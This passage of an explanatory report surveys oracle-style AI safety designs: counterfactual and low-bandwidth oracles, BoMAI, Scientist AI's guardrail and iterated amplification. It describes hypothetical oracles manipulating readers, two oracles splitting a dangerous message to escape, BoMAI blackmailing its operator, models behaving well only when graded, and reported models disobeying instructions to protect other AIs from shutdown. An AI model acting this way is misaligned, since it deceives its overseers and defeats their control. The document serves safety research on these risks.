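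The safest questions are about outcomes that don't change when people read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer if the oracle stayed silent is still the best when people hear it. Suppose the question is which of 26 companies will earn the most, and being named raises a company's profit by 3 per cent. If the oracle named company 2, its profit would rise from 24 to 24.72, still less than company 1's 25, so company 1 remains the only correct answer. If being named raises profit by 30 per cent, the oracle can make any of the top six companies the winner by naming it.

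Many useful questions have no obvious measure of success, because the overseer never sees how the rejected options would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that an overseer choosing research projects fund both the oracle's choice and a randomly selected project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The comparison can be entirely subjective, so the overseer doesn't have to define success in advance. The drug laboratory could do this if it had the money for a second animal test.

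Combining short answers can undo the protection. Suppose the overseer is confident that any five-bit message is safe, but wants to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. It could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each oracle would choose from 32 safe messages, but together they could produce 1,024, and nobody has checked that all of these are safe. If the overseer can't grade either half until both have arrived, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both collect the reward for escaping. The overseer can avoid this by checking and rewarding the first half, then shutting down that oracle before consulting the next.

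### What each design requires of the question

Choosing the questions is therefore a bigger job than deciding what one wants to know.

| | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | No fixed limit | Short enough that every permitted answer is safe |
| Grading | Automatic, using a source chosen in advance | Can include human judgment |
| Effect of the answer on the outcome | Makes published answers inaccurate | Must not change which answer is best |
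| Use of other oracles | Nobody may ask another oracle the same question after an erasure | The overseer must settle one oracle's reward before asking the next |

Automatic grading is hard to arrange. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to carry out the treatment even when the oracle's answer has been erased and nobody has read it. The grading system must also resist manipulation, because fooling it would raise the oracle's reward, whereas fooling a human reader would not. And if only one answer in a hundred is erased, the overseer needs about 100,000 questions to get a thousand graded answers.

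Asking a second oracle is banned because its forecast can change the first one's. Suppose that whenever an erasure hides the first oracle's forecast for company 20, an impatient firm asks another counterfactual oracle and publishes its forecast of 6. The company then earns 7.8. The first oracle can anticipate this, so it forecasts 7.8 instead of 6, and its forecast no longer describes a world without an oracle's influence.

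*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the erasures occur only inside the oracle's model of the world. The oracle computes which answer would be most accurate if people saw a blank screen, then shows people that answer. This avoids wasting answers, but the learning system has to predict how people would react to a blank screen, which never appears in its records. The paper suggests using cases where people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little as a blank screen. Routine use of a second oracle would cause trouble here too.

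### The 2019 contest for good questions

In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask the two kinds of oracle. He announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020).

Wei Dai won the $350 prize for counterfactual oracles with several proposals for predicting work that people would otherwise do themselves. In one, the oracle predicts the best posts that will appear on an AI safety forum over some future period, assuming nobody sees its prediction. If there is an erasure, a program compares the prediction with the real posts. If there isn't, researchers read something like their own future work early. This gets around the shortage of measurable quantities because F can be an entire document.

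Two entries shared the $350 prize for low-bandwidth oracles. In one, by the contributor William_S, people list lines of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI. The oracle picks one, another is chosen at random, and people spend equal time on both. The oracle is rewarded if its choice proves more useful. In the other, Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle where to look for evidence of the most serious crime now in progress or being planned, with rewards based on what investigators find. He noted that this could support a minimally intrusive police state, so an overseer could still do harm with a question that restrains the oracle.

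Another entrant worried that people might work harder on an experiment if they knew the oracle favoured it. In this proposal, the oracle ranks a million possible experiments, and a program picks three at random without revealing their ranks. People carry out all three, and experts judge the results before the program reveals the oracle's ranking.

The largest of the smaller prizes, $150, went to a contributor called cousin_it for finding a flaw. Suppose a counterfactual oracle predicts a message that people will write next week. If a hostile AI arises that week in the world where nobody reads the prediction, it might write the message itself, and an honest oracle would deliver its words to the present. If that message can include another oracle's prediction for the week after, hostile text could reach the present from much further in the future. The discussion produced a partial remedy, which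 is to stop using all oracles while an erased prediction is still running. This breaks the chain, but a hostile AI that arises within a single prediction period could still get a message through. The counterfactual design removes the oracle's motive to manipulate its readers, but it doesn't guarantee that a faithfully predicted document is safe to read.

### A sealed room instead of an erased answer

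A counterfactual oracle can't learn from a reader's opinion of its answer. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a system that can, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in text, reads the replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

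BoMAI chooses its replies to maximise reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world while the door is closed, and its rewards for that episode are final by the time the operator leaves. Gaining power outside would therefore not increase its reward, even if it could work out exactly how to get that power.

But BoMAI has to learn how its rewards work, and it could learn the wrong thing. For example, it might conclude that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell holds, and then try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes that number. To discourage such models, Cohen and colleagues give each possible model of the world a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs to predict events during an episode. They expect a model of the room alone to need less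 memory than a model of the room and the outside world, so a small β should favour models in which outside events don't affect the reward.

Their safety theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The true description of the environment is among the possibilities BoMAI considers.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that links the episode's rewards to outside effects of BoMAI's actions needs more memory than the true one.
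- Nobody has tampered with the computer, and no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

Under these assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models of the world approaches 1 as β approaches zero. Cohen and colleagues also proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses replies in its place.

The theorem implies that BoMAI eventually becomes safe but gives no date by which this happens. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough to plan for the outside world. Their evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. They note that among better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory.

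The first assumption requires a set of possibilities too large for anyone to run BoMAI as written. In the online discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a critic pointed out that the number of action sequences BoMAI's planning method evaluates grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The critic doubted that the result would be smarter than an equally large group of people. The reply was that a practical version would replace the exhaustive search with one that needs less computation.

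The sealed room also leaves the operator exposed to BoMAI's persuasion and threats. BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, so it has an incentive to be correct only when the operator can tell whether it is. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against an earlier proposal. They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it high rewards. They correctly note that the operator could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing, since BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator. However, the operator would have to stay calm enough to do this.

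### Whether a trained model would follow its reward

All these guarantees concern which answer earns the most reward, not whether training would produce a model that tries to earn it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued in the *Contest* discussion that showing manipulation brings no reward isn't enough, because what matters is which model training selects. Evan Hubinger, another entrant, expected most models that pursue goals to care about more than the erased cases. Such a model could behave perfectly whenever an erasure seemed likely and manipulate its readers otherwise.

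Christiano saw some reason for optimism. In ordinary training, developers collect data and then look for the model that predicts it best. They test every candidate on the same data, so none can score better by having changed the world. This removes much of the pressure towards self-fulfilling predictions, and Christiano doubted that the erasures were necessary.

Hudson lists four ways the problem could still arise. A model might learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected scores, taking into account how each forecast would affect readers. Companies might keep whichever models appear most accurate in use, and so favour the manipulative ones. A model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it knows it can influence the outcome. Developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradually adjusting a network's parameters, as they do today.

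A direct test would let people act on a language model's forecasts, then check whether the model prefers forecasts that become accurate because people believe them. *Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, 2026) addresses part of this question by giving GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro increasing amounts of information about how market prices and forecasts affect the economy they describe, then having them forecast past episodes such as the dot-com bubble. This can show whether the models understand the feedback, but not whether they would exploit it, because their forecasts cannot change past events.

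To gain by manipulating readers, a model has to predict how they will react. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), four language models predicted how far conversations with an AI would shift people's beliefs. Their predictions correlated with the real shifts at 0.38 to 0.46, so they accounted for roughly 14 to 21 per cent of the variation between people. The predictions were well above chance but far less accurate than Armstrong and O'Rourke assume.

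Feedback can also affect a model that has no plan. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) examines language models that retrain on data they helped to shape, so that each update can change the data for the next one. Wang and Cai (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, found that such a loop increased one form of bias and reduced another. These results suggest that an overseer should keep answers that people have read, and their consequences, out of the oracle's training data unless the overseer understands the oracle's influence on them, though neither result shows a preference for self-fulfilling forecasts.

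### How many questions anyone can grade

Both designs need graded answers, but the questions people care about most are often hard to grade. One option is to train on questions about the past, where the outcomes are known. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) had models generate their own reasoning, ranked it by how close the forecasts came to real outcomes, and trained the models on the rankings. This improved their forecasts without hand-selected data. Similarly, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tests models on experiments with known results.

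Questions about past events have the same advantage as an erasure, because a forecast made today can't change last year's result. The overseer can also grade the answers immediately. But the overseer mostly wants answers about the future, and a model that can tell past questions from future ones might treat them differently.

Another reply, from the contest entries, is that an overseer can make a question gradable by promising to do the work after an erasure, or by comparing the oracle's choice with a random one. Both methods take time and money. A forum post takes a few days to write, but a drug trial can take years, and an oracle would need many graded trials to learn. Graded examples are therefore hardest to collect for the rare and expensive decisions that suit oracles best.

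## Scientist AI, a predictor trained to have no stake in its answers

Scientist AI's developers would train it only to explain a fixed collection of past records, so unlike the counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles, it doesn't need anyone to grade its forecasts. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, launched the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build it. In July 2026 he and colleagues published a formal safety argument for the design, but no working system.

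The design is a response to Bengio's view that today's models pick up goals nobody gave them in two ways. They learn to imitate text by people, who write with purposes of their own, and developers then reward them for pleasing users or completing tasks. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, whose podcast often covers AI risk, Bengio mentions models that disobeyed their instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He attributes this to imitation, because protecting others like oneself is very human and brings the model no obvious reward.

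### From a supplier's brochure to a released answer

Suppose the director of the drug laboratory asks whether candidate C lowers blood pressure in rats. The evidence is a brochure in which the supplier says that it does, and a small trial at the laboratory.

Before training starts, software rewrites every source as statements that are either true or false. The brochure's claim becomes "The supplier's 2025 brochure stated that C lowers blood pressure", which is true whether or not the drug works. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. They reserve plain statements of fact for direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven statements, so the trial readings go in as facts and most other sources go in as communication acts. The paper sets requirements for this software but gives no algorithm for it.

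*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, explains the benefit with the example of an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Training an ordinary language model on this text would make it more likely to repeat the claim. Scientist AI would treat each copy only as further evidence about the people who write such things.

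Next, developers train a neural network called the predictor, or Q. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true if x is true. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a prior (a probability assigned before seeing any evidence) and updating it on every record.

For example, suppose one in five compounds like C works. The supplier would praise 90 per cent of the compounds that work and 60 per cent of those that don't, so the brochure raises the probability that C works only from 20 to 27 per cent. The laboratory's trial would give a positive result for 80 per cent of the compounds that work and 10 per cent of those that don't, so a positive result would then raise the probability to 75 per cent.

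Nobody could do this calculation exactly for a huge dataset, so Q approximates it. Q can answer immediately or work more slowly through intermediate steps, for which another trained model, the Explainer, generates relevant statements such as "C relaxes the walls of blood vessels". Q might give this statement a 60 per cent chance of being true, and estimate that C has a 95 per cent chance of working if the statement is true and 45 per cent if it isn't. The weighted average is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 45 = 75 per cent, and the director can read the steps. In practice the system would average over a small random sample of such statements.

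During training, whenever a record reports someone's claim, the Explainer must also propose the statement that the claim is true. Q therefore has to estimate the probability that C lowers blood pressure, not just the probability that a supplier would say so.

The director receives Q's answer only through ordinary program code, called the scaffold. The scaffold passes the director's question to Q, then asks Q how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it isn't. People must choose the harm but can describe it in ordinary language. The guardrail compares the two probabilities by their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of the answer.

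Suppose the harm is a serious poisoning at the laboratory, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening if the scaffold withholds the answer. With α = 0.5, the scaffold would release an answer that raised this chance to 0.11 per cent, because the log-odds would rise by only about 0.1. It would withhold an answer that raised the chance to 0.3 per cent, because the log-odds would rise by about 1.1. For rare harms, the guardrail responds mostly to proportional changes, so it would also block an answer that raised the chance from one in a million to three in a million.

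This comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes isn't, for example when a doctor urgently needs advice about an overdose, and they leave such cases for separate analysis.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Boxing confines a finished system that may already have goals. Bengio and colleagues instead try to prevent goals from forming, so that the predictor never prefers some outcomes to others.

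Their main tool is consequence-invariant training, which never rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause or would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning (training by reward) aimed at real-world results. It also rules out keeping whichever version of a predictor is most accurate in use, which Hudson listed among the ways manipulation could arise.

The predictor can still learn about consequences. Its training can include questions about what would happen if the laboratory published a result, and a later training run can use records of what happened after earlier answers. But the dataset stays fixed during each run. Ordinary training also has this feature, which gave Christiano some optimism.

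Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally, by relabelling possible futures. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats each predictor exactly as it treats that predictor's counterpart under every relabelling that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged.

They illustrate the idea with a marker that moves left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's published forecast if that forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. Any forecast in that range is therefore self-fulfilling. A predictor with a hidden goal could drive the marker towards +10 by publishing 75 per cent whenever the marker was below +10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above.

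In this example, swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give mirror-image forecasts at mirror-image positions. If it publishes 75 per cent at −5, it must publish 25 per cent at +5, which pushes the marker away from +10. The predictor could still steer the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap and add that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they don't analyse. It isn't obvious what would count as the mirror image of a real disaster, such as an AI copying itself to an outside server.

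They proved that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. A partly trained predictor generally won't be consequence-invariant because its errors are lopsided, so they apply the requirement to the training process instead. They concede that it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training met the formal requirement.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Christiano and Hubinger's worry about counterfactual oracles, that training might produce a manipulative model without ever rewarding manipulation, applies here too. Bengio and colleagues answer it with an argument that has three premises:

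1. Serious harm requires many wrong answers that fit together. The predictor would have to keep giving the guardrail low estimates of harm for steps that are actually dangerous.
2. Very few randomly initialised predictors make that pattern of errors. This remains true when one compares only predictors that are equally far from the Bayesian posterior overall.
3. Training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous predictors, so it shouldn't make them much more common.

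Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. They suppose that to severely harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each user, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale. Their theorem does not assume independence, and without independence the number could be vastly larger. A neural network applies what it has learned to many similar cases, so a single mistaken rule, such as "encouraging replies are harmless", could produce thousands of errors at once. Q keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over time, but a network can repeat a mistake without memory. Bengio and colleagues agree that such a systematic misreading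 could be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would tend to conflict with paraphrases, implications and contradictions elsewhere in the data, and training penalises such conflicts.

The paper's main result, Theorem 5.26, puts the argument into a formula. It sorts predictors into bands by their loss, which measures their overall disagreement with the Bayesian posterior. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the most that training can multiply this fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training:

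probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band at the start, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite and training reaches only predictors that were possible at the start |
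| R is small | Argued from geometry |
| C is small | Argued from the absence of a training signal |
| Training brings Q close to the posterior | Assumed |
| The ideal predictor would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

The proof of the bound takes only a few lines, so the safety argument depends mostly on C and R being small. Nobody can directly compute either number in practice. The geometric argument for a small R is that a predictor can go wrong on an astronomical number of questions, while a particular harm depends on a much smaller set. An appendix turns this into an exponentially small bound under further assumptions. The bound weakens if the harmful errors barely affect the loss. To make such errors affect it more, Bengio and colleagues require questions about harm to receive a meaningful share of the training weight.

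The assumption about the ideal predictor is needed because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. Suppose 40 answers each raise the log-odds of a poisoning by 0.1. With α = 0.5, every answer would pass, but if the increases add up, they multiply the odds by about 55. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

"Dangerous" also has a narrow meaning here. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would add too much risk under the Bayesian posterior. That estimate may differ from the real risk. If the data contain no evidence that C damages the human liver, a predictor that rates C as safe could match the posterior perfectly, and the theorem would not protect the people who took C.

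Researchers could test the argument by training many predictors from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones within a narrow band of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it, because the search might have missed some.

### Who asks the questions

The director still writes the original question, but the scaffold chooses what to ask next. It writes the question about harm, may search databases or run other tools, and decides whether to release the answer. Software therefore does much of the overseer's job. Bengio and colleagues require every choice the scaffold makes to follow explicit criteria that people can audit.

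The Explainer is harder to audit because it is a trained model and chooses which intermediate statements Q evaluates. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that it can be allowed to produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as Q evaluates them neutrally. Neutral evaluation works better against false statements than against omissions. If the Explainer never proposes that C damages the liver, Q may never evaluate that possibility. Training should discourage such omissions when they make predictions worse, but it may do little about an omission that matters only in a few unusual cases.

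Fornasiere and colleagues would also require members of the public to phrase their questions in the factual form, and would not let them ask how particular agents would behave. Otherwise, someone could get instructions for making LSD by asking what an expert chemist would do in their position.

A scaffold can also turn the predictor into an agent by listing possible actions, querying Q for how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal without causing harm, and carrying out the best one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he wants to build such an agent. He worries that if developers trained the part that chooses actions separately from the guardrail, it could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He would therefore train the two parts together and keep the agent away from actions where the guardrail's estimates are unreliable.

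### When an answer changes the outcome

Scientist AI, unlike a counterfactual oracle, predicts what will happen if people read its answer. The scaffold queries Q for the probability of y if the system were to publish the forecast q. Because the question fixes q, it has a single correct answer even when several forecasts would be self-fulfilling.

The scaffold then looks for a value of q that matches Q's answer. In the example of the newspaper and the bank run, it would find 10, 60 and 90 per cent. It could publish 10 per cent because that forecast has the lowest predicted harm. If no forecast would come true exactly, it could choose one that comes close.

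This moves the choice from the trained network to a rule that people can inspect, but someone still has to write the rule. Bengio's example is an election in which voters trust the AI so much that whichever candidate it names will win. Checking for harm may not help if both candidates seem acceptable. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the least committal forecast about the future. With two candidates, that would presumably be the self-fulfilling forecast closest to even odds.

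Fornasiere and colleagues also say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem. Heitzig's method has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small artificial situations in which forecasts influence events and adding the results to the training data.

### Objections to the design

Outside mathematics and the laboratory sciences, almost all the records will be communication acts, so Q might answer a factual question about history or psychology by predicting what people would say. Bengio and colleagues reply that training should favour facts, because one fact can explain many people's statements more simply than a separate explanation for each. But a widely shared mistake can do the same, so their reply is weakest where most people agree and nobody has taken direct measurements. They treat the claim that training favours facts as a premise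 to test, for example by asking Q about the same claim both as a fact and as something people would say, then comparing the answers.

The Scientist AI proposal's claim about moral questions is more modest. The system can record that someone said torture is wrong without taking a position on whether moral claims can be true or false. If such claims can be true, the design doesn't guarantee that Q will converge on the truth.

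A model might also represent something internally that its answers never reveal. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Scientist AI helps because its intermediate steps are ordinary sentences, which the overseer can ask about. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of a network's knowledge may not be expressible in sentences, so their approach only partly solves the problem. The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes such a system as one that may withhold knowledge but won't lie. This is only partly reassuring for a guardrail, because failing to report a danger could be as harmful as lying about it.

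Exact Bayesian calculation is impossible at this scale, and the data will always be incomplete, so the system will make errors. Bengio and colleagues would deal with these by leaving safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. This requires the system to recognise when its estimates are unreliable, and a director who received "noprediction" for every difficult question would soon stop using it. Bengio and colleagues also argue that approximating the calculation doesn't by itself create a reward for steering the world, which seems right.

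*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, an outside critique, argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method has practical and theoretical flaws. The essay also objects to the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. The 2026 design partly avoids this objection because Q models the effects of its own published answers.

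Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports another criticism that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio replies that developers can reuse existing network designs, training techniques and raw text, changing only the training objective and how they present the data. He also disputes the claim that a predictor must be less capable than an agent because it can't experiment. He says a predictor could learn from records of other agents' actions, and scaffolding could use it to work out which experiment would be most informative. But he accepts that a full-scale agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which is more than LawZero can afford.

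### What the argument excludes and what exists so far

The safety argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. A person could use accurate answers to make a poison, or the laboratory could waste its budget because Q was honestly wrong about C. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberately manipulated data, interactions between several predictors, and questions designed to fool the system, which users of any public version would almost certainly try.

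LawZero was still developing Scientist AI in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that its immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for much more. He thought this would be enough for a proof of concept.

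LawZero plans to train small models from scratch, with fewer than 10 billion weights (the adjustable numbers in a network). It also plans to fine-tune (further train) existing models and measure whether they become more honest without losing ability. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee applies only to training from scratch. An existing model may have acquired goals from its earlier training. Bengio expects that the first versions probably won't meet all the conditions of the theory, so the evidence for trusting them will have to come from experiments.

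## Splitting a task into subquestions the overseer writes

In the Scientist AI design, a trained model proposes the intermediate statements that lead to an answer. Iterated amplification gives a similar job to the overseer, who breaks a hard question into easier ones and puts each to a separate copy of the model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed it as a way to train AI on tasks that people can neither do nor grade well, such as designing a city's transport system. Training on a question has four steps:

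1. The overseer writes a subquestion and gives it to a copy of the current model.
2. After reading the answer, the overseer writes another subquestion for another copy, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
3. The overseer combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that combined answer when someone asks it the original question directly.

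The improved model then answers the next set of subquestions. In the first round, the model's answers are random, so it can learn only what the overseer could have answered alone. Once it can answer simple questions, the overseer can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, which the model then learns to answer too. With three subquestions per question, ten perfect rounds would produce a model that imitates a tree with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions at the bottom. In the notation of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Amp(M) is a human answering questions with help from a model M, and training repeatedly makes M imitate Amp(M).

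### Two rounds in the drug laboratory

Suppose the director wants to know whether to test candidate C or candidate F in animals. In an early round, the model can do little more than read a table, so the director uses it to help answer a smaller question about liver damage. By a later round, the model has learned to answer that kind of question itself.

| Round | Who answers | What they see | Answer |
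|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Copy 1 | C's cell-test results and "What share of the liver cells died?" | 8 per cent |
| Early | Copy 2 | F's cell-test results and the same question | 31 per cent |
| Early | Director | Both answers and "Which is more likely to harm the liver?" | F |
| Later | Copy 3 | Safety records for C and F, and "Which is more likely to harm the liver?" | F |
| Later | Copy 4 | Trial results for C and F, and "Which lowers blood pressure more?" | F, slightly |
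| Later | Director | Both answers and "Which should we test?" | C |

None of the copies recommended C. The director decided that a slightly larger fall in blood pressure was not worth a much greater risk to the liver. Christiano and colleagues hope that the model will learn such value judgments from how people combine answers, because there is no outside measure of a good answer.

### What the overseer gains

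Copy 1 doesn't know that its answer will affect a choice between C and F, so even if it wanted the laboratory to pick F, it wouldn't know to exaggerate the damage from C. Copy 3 can tell that C and F are alternatives, so this protection weakens towards the top of the tree.

The director also chooses which topics the copies address. A single model writing a memo could dwell on blood pressure and leave out the liver, but here the liver comes up because the director asks about it. This control is incomplete. The director reads each answer before writing the next subquestion, so a copy's false alarm can still affect what the director asks.

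Two features of the 2018 method further weaken the overseer's control. People are too slow to write every subquestion, so a second model learns to imitate the overseer's choices and writes most of them. Christiano and colleagues also use the subquestions only during training. The finished model receives the original question whole, and they expect it to reach its answers in ways that may not resemble the overseer's method at all. Anyone who then asks it "C or F?" is again consulting an ordinary oracle. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version in which the overseer, helped by the model, also inspects the model at intervals during training. Another option is to keep splitting questions when using the finished model, which requires running many more copies.

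### Dividing a task one does not understand

The director asked about the liver because toxicologists already know that drugs can damage it. When a problem is beyond the overseer's understanding, they may not know which subquestions matter. There may also be subquestions that no copy can answer reliably, which is how the obfuscated arguments problem, known from debate, arises here.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the division needn't be efficient, because the model can learn something even if ten copies working together do only slightly better than one. They also point out that organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, and that copies trained only to solve the problem in front of them would have no politics, though that last assumption is in doubt when the model is untrusted.

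Their experiments avoided the difficulty by using a hand-written program to divide the tasks. In one of the five tasks, each of 64 items points to another, and the model must find where a chain of, for example, 40 moves ends. The program asks one copy of the model where the first 20 moves lead, then asks another where 20 more lead from there. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did when trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per task, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The copies saw all the data for each problem, so the experiments tested the learning method but not the benefit of hiding the whole task. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments also did not test whether people can divide real problems.

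According to the survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), having people divide a task works well when the procedure is known, as in designing, writing and testing software. People can add steps that catch a model's known weaknesses, but a fixed list of steps adapts poorly to unusual cases. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training a stronger AI to divide tasks, because it is hard for people to do this for complex ones. The overseer would then not need to know how to divide the task, but the untrusted model would be choosing the questions.

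### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Factored cognition is the idea that people can do difficult thinking in small pieces, with each person seeing only one piece. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested part of this idea in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then defended the claim, whether or not it was true, with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge assessed a single step, which was either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotations. A claim passed only if every step passed.

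Ought analysed 49 of these arguments, with about four steps each and at least four judges per step. At the best settings for combining the judges' opinions, 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones passed. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the data. At another plausible setting, only 60 per cent of the claims that passed were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and arguments with subclaims did not do clearly better than arguments that went straight to quotations.

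Requiring every step to pass makes it more likely that a true claim will be rejected. If judges pass each sound step 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a sound four-step argument passes only 41 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues work out how much easier each small check must be to offset the added chances of error. In their example, a person checks a product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Five small random tests meet the targets for both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a product, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort does not. The example relies on assumed figures for how hard people find each check.

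Ought's judges also lost context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but this was hard to show in a quotation of 200 characters. Judges were also bad at noticing missing evidence, which is worrying when the model they oversee may leave things out. This weakness contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed in Ought's closer study of the errors.

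In this experiment, the experts who had read the whole review chose the pieces. The experiment therefore tested whether people can judge the pieces, not whether an overseer who hasn't read the whole review can choose the right ones.

### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) used a fixed rule to divide the task. A program cut each book into about 200 passages for a version of GPT-3 to summarise, then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again, and repeated this until one summary remained. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries at single points in this tree, without reading the book. Collecting the same data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Each summary was also its own episode, so the model received no reward for what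 happened to a summary further up the tree, a separation that low-bandwidth oracles also need.

Wu and colleagues ran their final test on 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had never seen. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Of the best model's summaries, over 5 per cent scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5, but the average was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because errors accumulated from one stage to the next. The people training the model on the upper stages compared each summary only with the summaries it was based on, so they could not catch mistakes those summaries already contained.

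The program supplied earlier summaries as context, but the model still misread a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand. It reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. Wu and colleagues also worry that the method could miss a love or resentment that builds up through details too small for any chapter summary. The laboratory could miss a danger in the same way if three reports each contained a faint warning sign. However, a reader who doubts a statement can often trace it back through the tree to the original passage.

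### When the model does the dividing

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested the opposite arrangement, in which the model writes the subquestions. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average and answered them. People then answered the ones it was unsure about, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The researchers tried this on questions where the model had little confidence in its own answer:

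| Type of question | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | +25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | +18 |
| Facts that require a web search | +10 |
| Detecting deception | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −42 |

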